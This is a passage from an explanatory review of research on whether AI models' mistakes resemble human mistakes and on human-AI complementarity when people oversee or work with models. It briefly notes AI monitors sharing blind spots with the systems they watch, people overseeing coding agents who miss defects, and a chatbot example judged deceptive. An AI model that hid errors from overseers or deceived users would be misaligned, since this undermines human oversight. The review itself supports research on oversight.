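CAPA is $(c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}})/(1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}})$, which corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency. Suppose two models are each certain of every answer and each get 30 of 100 four-option questions wrong. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52.

| The models' mistakes | Error consistency | Same answers | CAPA |
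|---|---|---|---|
| Same 30 questions, same wrong answers | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Same 30 questions, different wrong answers | 1 | 70% | 0.38 |
| 30 different questions each | −0.43 | 40% | −0.25 |

CAPA uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, so two identical models score 1 only if they are always certain. If they are unsure, they score less, because two random draws from the same probabilities can differ. If both always gave 0.7 to the right answer and 0.1 to each of the others, they would score zero. A rise in CAPA can therefore come from models becoming more confident, even if their first choices don't become more alike.

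Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA, a measure of similarity, for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and it also appeared in models with an unusual architecture.

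Greater confidence might account for some of the trend, but the researchers found it with other measures of similarity too. Kim and colleagues also found it when they looked only at the answers models gave. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if both were generally accurate. Models also agreed more often if they came from the same developer, had the same architecture or were similar in size.

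Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar effect of shared origin in 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They read each model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its written answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families, so models with different origins still shared many mistakes.

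Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) reported a more extreme figure in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't say whether this includes questions that only one model missed, on which agreement is automatic. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would already average 67% by chance.

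The questions caused some of the shared mistakes. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models hadn't received or on a recent court ruling, and in others the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". People without the document would have struggled too. No lawyers or students took the test for comparison.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models of similar ability agreed more than models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, they did not correct for accuracy. Two models that are right 90.5% and 86.9% of the time must give the same answer to at least 77% of the questions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they make similar mistakes.

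People and models answered the same ARC puzzles, so we can test whether models resemble one another more than they resemble people. The correlations between success rates were 0.49 to 0.82 for pairs of model configurations and 0.30 to 0.34 between models and people. Half of the six pairs compared GPT-OSS with itself at a different level of effort, but every pair was more strongly correlated than any model was with people.

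The results on political-science texts are similar. In the more reliable tasks, on texts where the coders disagreed, two models gave the same label about 73% of the time, while a model matched any one coder about 55% of the time. Choosing these texts biases the comparison against people, because no model can match all three coders when they disagree. A fairer comparison would use texts chosen without looking at anyone's labels.

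## Whether human-like mistakes are desirable

The case for giving models more human-like mistakes rests on three claims:

- The classes that people confuse really are similar, so a model that confuses the same ones has learned something true about them.
- People can anticipate the kinds of mistakes they make themselves.
- Existing safeguards catch human mistakes, so they would also catch a model's mistakes of the same kind.

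The main argument against making classifiers err like humans is that a person who checks a model's work can help only where the model is wrong and the person is right.

### What people's confusions reflect

The evidence that resembling humans helps a classifier comes mainly from training. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the spread of human answers for each picture instead of a single "hard" label, and the networks became slightly more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. The human answers probably contained information that the hard labels lacked.

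But human answers also reflect haste, carelessness and ignorance. Some of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H probably comes from slips, and even the trained participants in Shankar and colleagues' study all misclassified some of the same dog photographs. A model that copied those errors would reproduce gaps in people's knowledge of dog breeds.

People can also be wrong about what is fair. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models on eight sets of questions. One set used legislation and medical sources to test judgments about when groups of people should be treated differently. People working without help got only 38% of its 58 test questions right, and the models were often right where people were wrong. People's mistakes could come from prejudice or lack of knowledge, and classifiers should not reproduce either.

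Matching human errors can also reduce accuracy. A model that outperforms people would have to make more mistakes to fail on all the inputs they fail on. On the 17 sets of altered images, many models are too accurate to reach the highest possible error consistency. In Wolff and colleagues' tests, the blur that made one model's errors more human-like also made the model less accurate.

A model can rank the wrong classes as people do without losing accuracy. It can classify every cat correctly and still have "dog" as its second guess. The claim about similarity therefore supports human-like second guesses much better than it supports making mistakes on the same inputs as people.

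### Whether people can anticipate a model's mistakes

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human errors are fairly easy to predict. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and often admit that they don't know. But language models might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and they are as confident when wrong as when right.

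Schneier and Sanders wrote about the models of early 2025 and gave examples rather than measurements. Later evidence only partly supports them. When language models failed questions written for students, they often chose the students' most common wrong answer. Models also tend to state less confidence in their wrong answers. Shi and colleagues found that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give 50%. Using agreement among three people as the measure of confidence gave 64%. All these figures may be higher than they would be on a single task, because they combine tasks of different difficulty.

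People usually see only a few of a model's answers before deciding what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they make that judgement. They asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates did not change. When they did, BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict the changes from the text of the two questions.

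These expectations determine how well a model performs in use. If $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of a model's use that people devote to question $x$, and $t(x, f(x))$ is 1 when model $f$ answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, the model's accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x)).$$

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first model ask it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. Users of the second see it solve a hard problem, conclude that it can do all mathematics, and ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but a third of its answers are wrong.

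Vafa and colleagues tested eight models, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. GPT-4 matched expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. They concluded that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are serious.

The reported scores only weakly support that conclusion. Wrong answers are weighted so heavily that the score almost entirely measures how much people would distrust a model, on average, on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392, so people would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4 on those questions and 61% confident in Alpaca. The score also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 gets fewer questions wrong. The calculus example shows that mistaken expectations can matter, but these results aren't evidence that they made GPT-4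 worse in practice.

### An experiment with easy and hard tasks

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested whether less human-like errors put people off more. They showed 577 adults in the United States an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. In half of the groups, it failed on the simplest diagrams, which people would find easy, and in the other half, on the most complex. Participants guessed before each attempt whether it would succeed, and earned ten cents for each correct guess.

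They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. The best strategy is therefore to bid what the chance is worth.

People who had seen one failure bid an average of 27 cents, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams mattered less. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The researchers had predicted that failures on easy diagrams would reduce bids more.

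This result doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because the margin of error includes a reduction of three or four cents, which is at least as large as the reduction that two additional failures caused. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of about five cents.

Other results from the experiment suggest that people did notice whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks. The change in their ratings of how useful AI would be to them was significantly less favourable after easy-task errors than after hard-task errors. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate when it failed on easy tasks. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task errors. Perhaps those who followed AI more already expected it to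 fail at simple things.

The bids didn't follow the number of failures closely either. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants saw, each chance would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. These values span 20 cents, but average bids varied by only six. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their skill may have lowered the bids. If people responded this weakly to how often the tool failed, it is less surprising that they also responded weakly to where it failed.

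An average bid also measures how much people rely on a tool, not whether they can tell which tasks it will fail on. The pattern of failures in this experiment was easy to learn, because the tool always failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. People might have relied on the tool less if its failures had been scattered. The experiment used only one kind of task, and it varied which diagrams the tool got wrong, not whether its errors resembled human ones.

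How much people rely on a tool can be a poor guide to whether it helps them. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites research in which an object detector's mistakes made its users perform worse without reducing their trust in it.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people can easily predict what it can do. Users need to know where a system will fail, and human-like mistakes are only one way to help them know.

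### Safeguards made for human mistakes

Schneier and Sanders list many ways institutions guard against human errors. Casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards, and courts hear appeals. Safeguards like these could also work for models if their mistakes were human-like. Schneier and Sanders therefore propose research on making models' mistakes more human-like and on building new safeguards for mistakes that aren't. One new safeguard, which would annoy a person, is to ask a model the same question many times in different words and combine the answers.

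Many existing safeguards work regardless of what caused the mistake. Counting surgical instruments reveals a missing one whether a tired nurse or a faulty robot left it in the patient. But copyediting and appeals rely on another person noticing the error, so they work best when that person wouldn't make the same mistake.

Schneier and Sanders suggest making mistakes more human-like with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The training could penalise unintelligible mistakes more than others. But people can penalise only the mistakes they notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that the remaining errors will resemble the ones people miss, and that further training could make them harder to find.

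The same paper argues that "alien mistakes", which people would not make, can also be hard to spot. Anyone will notice a claim that cabbages eat goats, but a reviewer looking for the errors programmers usually make may miss a strange flaw deep in a long program.

*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) observed 36 people as they oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they missed defects that caused no visible failure because they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed them. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The study did not compare human-like defects with other kinds, so it doesn't show which are easier to miss.

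### Why a second decider should fail elsewhere

In the earlier example, a person gets 10 of 100 images wrong and a model gets 20 wrong. If someone could always pick the right answer when either of them gave it, the only remaining errors would be on images that both got wrong. The combined score would be 98% if they shared two errors and 93% if they shared seven, compared with 90% for the person alone.

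A real chooser sometimes picks the wrong answer. If it is right on a share $q$ of the images that only one of them gets right, then

$$\text{team accuracy} = P(\text{both right}) + q \times P(\text{exactly one right}).$$

| Shared errors | Images only one gets right | Perfect chooser | $q$ needed to match the person alone | Team accuracy if $q$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100% | 0.67 | 94.0% |
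| 2 | 26 | 98% | 0.69 | 92.8% |
| 7 | 16 | 93% | 0.81 | 89.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 1 | 88.0% |

The more their errors overlap, the less a person and a classifier gain from being combined, and the better the chooser has to be just to match the person alone. A chooser that is right 80% of the time does better than the person when there are two shared errors, but slightly worse when there are seven. Liu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this, since adding a person improved a classifier's accuracy more than adding a second classifier did, even though the person was less accurate.

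When a person and a model both misclassify an image, it also matters whether they give the same wrong answer. Suppose the person labels a cat as a dog before seeing the model's answer. If the model's label is "truck", the disagreement gives the person a reason to look again, but if it is also "dog", they have no such reason. High misclassification agreement therefore makes shared errors harder to catch with this kind of check.

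Even an inaccurate adviser can help if it notices things that the person it advises misses. Suppose a safety inspector misses 20 of 100 hazards, and an AI system finds only half of all hazards. If the AI's misses are unrelated to the inspector's, it will find about 10 of those 20, but if it misses everything the inspector misses, it will find none of them. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this argument for AI as a safety adviser, and accepts that the AI's false alarms will waste some time. It argues that the greatest danger is that people will defer to the AI uncritically, because they will then repeat its errors.

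### How much overlap a team can tolerate

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, May 2026) proposed a limit on how much two deciders' errors can overlap if their team is to be more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity. In the paper's model, each decider answers a yes-or-no question and gives a level of confidence, and a fixed rule combines these into the team's answer. The model assumes that each decider receives a signal with bell-shaped random noise, and that a stronger signal produces more confidence.

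They measure overlap by the correlation between the two deciders' errors, which equals error consistency when both are equally accurate. If the correlation is below a threshold $\rho^*$, some rule can beat the better decider. At or above the threshold, no rule that uses only answers and confidence can. Their explanation is that when errors overlap heavily, the few remaining disagreements occur mostly when both deciders are unsure, so confidence is a poor guide to which one is right.

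The threshold itself is not reliable. For two deciders with the same accuracy $a$, Guo, Wu and Yiu's formula becomes

$$\rho^* \approx \frac{a^2}{1-a}.$$

This equals 0.5 when both deciders are guessing, which matches the paper's statement that the threshold is close to the accuracy for deciders near chance. But it rises to 0.9 at an accuracy of 0.6 and to 3.2 at 0.8, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper gives 0.8 as the threshold for two deciders who are right 80% of the time. It also says that nearly perfect deciders need almost uncorrelated errors, which contradicts a threshold that rises with accuracy.

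The impossibility result also depends on assumptions about confidence. Suppose two deciders are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. They disagree on 3.2% of the questions. The team's accuracy is 80% if it picks between their answers at random on those questions, and 81.6% if it always picks the right one. Overlap in errors always limits the gain, but it rules out any gain only if confidence is uninformative about who is right.

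Guo, Wu and Yiu tested their predictions on people and models that had sorted pictures into 16 classes. Pairs of a person and a model below the predicted threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points. The other pairs gained 0.3, which could have been due to chance. These results fit the general idea that less overlap helps. But the paper reports 4,000 pairs, although its 145 people and 20 models could form only 2,900 different ones, and it doesn't explain the difference.

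They also offer the theory as an explanation for a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. They suggest that the human and the AI in most of those teams probably made too many of the same errors. But they didn't measure the overlap, and people may instead have trusted wrong advice. The theory also doesn't cover discussion, in which two deciders might reach an answer that neither had at first.

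### People with AI advice

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues measured how often people and Sonnet were wrong on the same questions. They used 3,957 questions about, for example, whether a chatbot had been deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer of three people for each question. People working alone were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22.0%, compared with 13.0% if their errors had been independent. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had given it would therefore score 78.0%.

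Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, which fits other evidence that language models resemble one another more than they resemble people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier related study, warns that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. In Shi and colleagues' data, always picking the better answer from a person and a model would score at least 78.1% on the test questions, whichever model was used, compared with 74.9% for picking between the two models' answers. The researchers had selected tasks on which a model scored below 70%, so people would probably add less on tasks that models usually get right.

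No real rule for choosing between the answers came close to that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pairing. For each one, they reported the rule that did best on the test questions themselves, which favours the rules. These rules still scored, on average, 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the model.

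The researchers also tried helping people before they answered. Some saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a reason. Others worked with Gemini, which split the question into smaller parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Type of help | People's overall accuracy | Change where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
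| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% to 20.6% |
| Question divided up by Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% to 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet preferred the answer "not deceptive", and two of the three people who saw its suggestions agreed.

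The researchers didn't assign people to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. But people were more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, which is what we would expect if they were following its advice. Their errors would then resemble the model's, even if the model's errors are nothing like those a person would make alone.

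In November 2026, Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reported the same pattern in a reanalysis of an older experiment that did use random assignment. Its 1,621 participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone, and the rest first saw an AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Change where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
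|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84.0% | 87.7% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 84.0% | 81.5% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Law-school test | 65.0% | 58.2% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

On all 23 items the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people alone. People with the AI were still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right on less than about 63% of the book reviews and people had responded to its advice in the same way, the advice would have made them less accurate. The teams also achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they could have made over the better of the person and the AI by always choosing correctly between their answers.

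Riedl and Weidmann found better results when people could talk to the AI. In a separate experiment, 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and morality, first alone and then with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama alone was less accurate than people. People improved even on questions the chatbot usually got wrong by itself.

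Conversation may let people question and correct an answer. But the two experiments also used different tasks and models. Everyone in the advice experiment saw the same wrong answers, whereas a chatbot that usually gets a question wrong may still have got it right in a particular conversation.

People who paid more attention in their messages to what the chatbot knew did better when working with it, but not significantly better when working alone. This suggests that anticipating a model's strengths and weaknesses may be partly a skill, though well-written messages may have helped for other reasons.

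Both studies show that people often adopt a model's mistakes when they see its answer first, though neither varied how human-like those mistakes were. This tendency could cancel the benefit of a model that makes different mistakes than people do. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, or giving them the model's evidence without its answer.

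Even a team that achieves complementarity may not be worth having. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that two very poor decision-makers can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Complementarity also doesn't account for the size of the improvement or the resources it takes, and nobody can measure it until the right answers are known. In Shi and colleagues' study, for example, help from a model sometimes made people much slower without making them more accurate.

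### Different uses call for different mistakes

When a model acts alone, what matters most is how often it is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. If a driverless train fails to detect a person on the track, the harm is the same whether or not a human driver would have missed them too. Human-like confusions are useful here only if they make the model's mistakes rarer or less harmful. Whoever decides when the model may act alone also needs to know where it fails, but they can learn this from any clear pattern of mistakes, human-like or not.

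If a person checks a model's work, the model should make its mistakes on cases the person gets right, and those mistakes should be easy to see. A reviewer who sees a photograph of a cat labeled "truck" will notice the mistake at once, but a reviewer who sees only a list of labels won't. If reviewers have time to check only part of the work, it also helps if the mistakes are clustered, as Schneier and Sanders say human mistakes are. For example, a model that fails mainly on vehicles would suit a reviewer who knows vehicles well, because the reviewer would know where to look and how to correct the mistakes.

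A model that stands in for people should make the mistakes people make. For example, a teacher might use one to try out exam questions before giving them to students. Gemini 3 Flash got nearly everything right in the physics test described earlier, so it would have made that test look far too easy. A useful substitute would have to choose each wrong answer about as often as students do, which requires a range of simulated students rather than one model that keeps making the same mistake. It should also reproduce careless slips if the purpose is to forecast exam marks, but not if the teacher wants to find out what students misunderstand, because the slips would make that harder to see.
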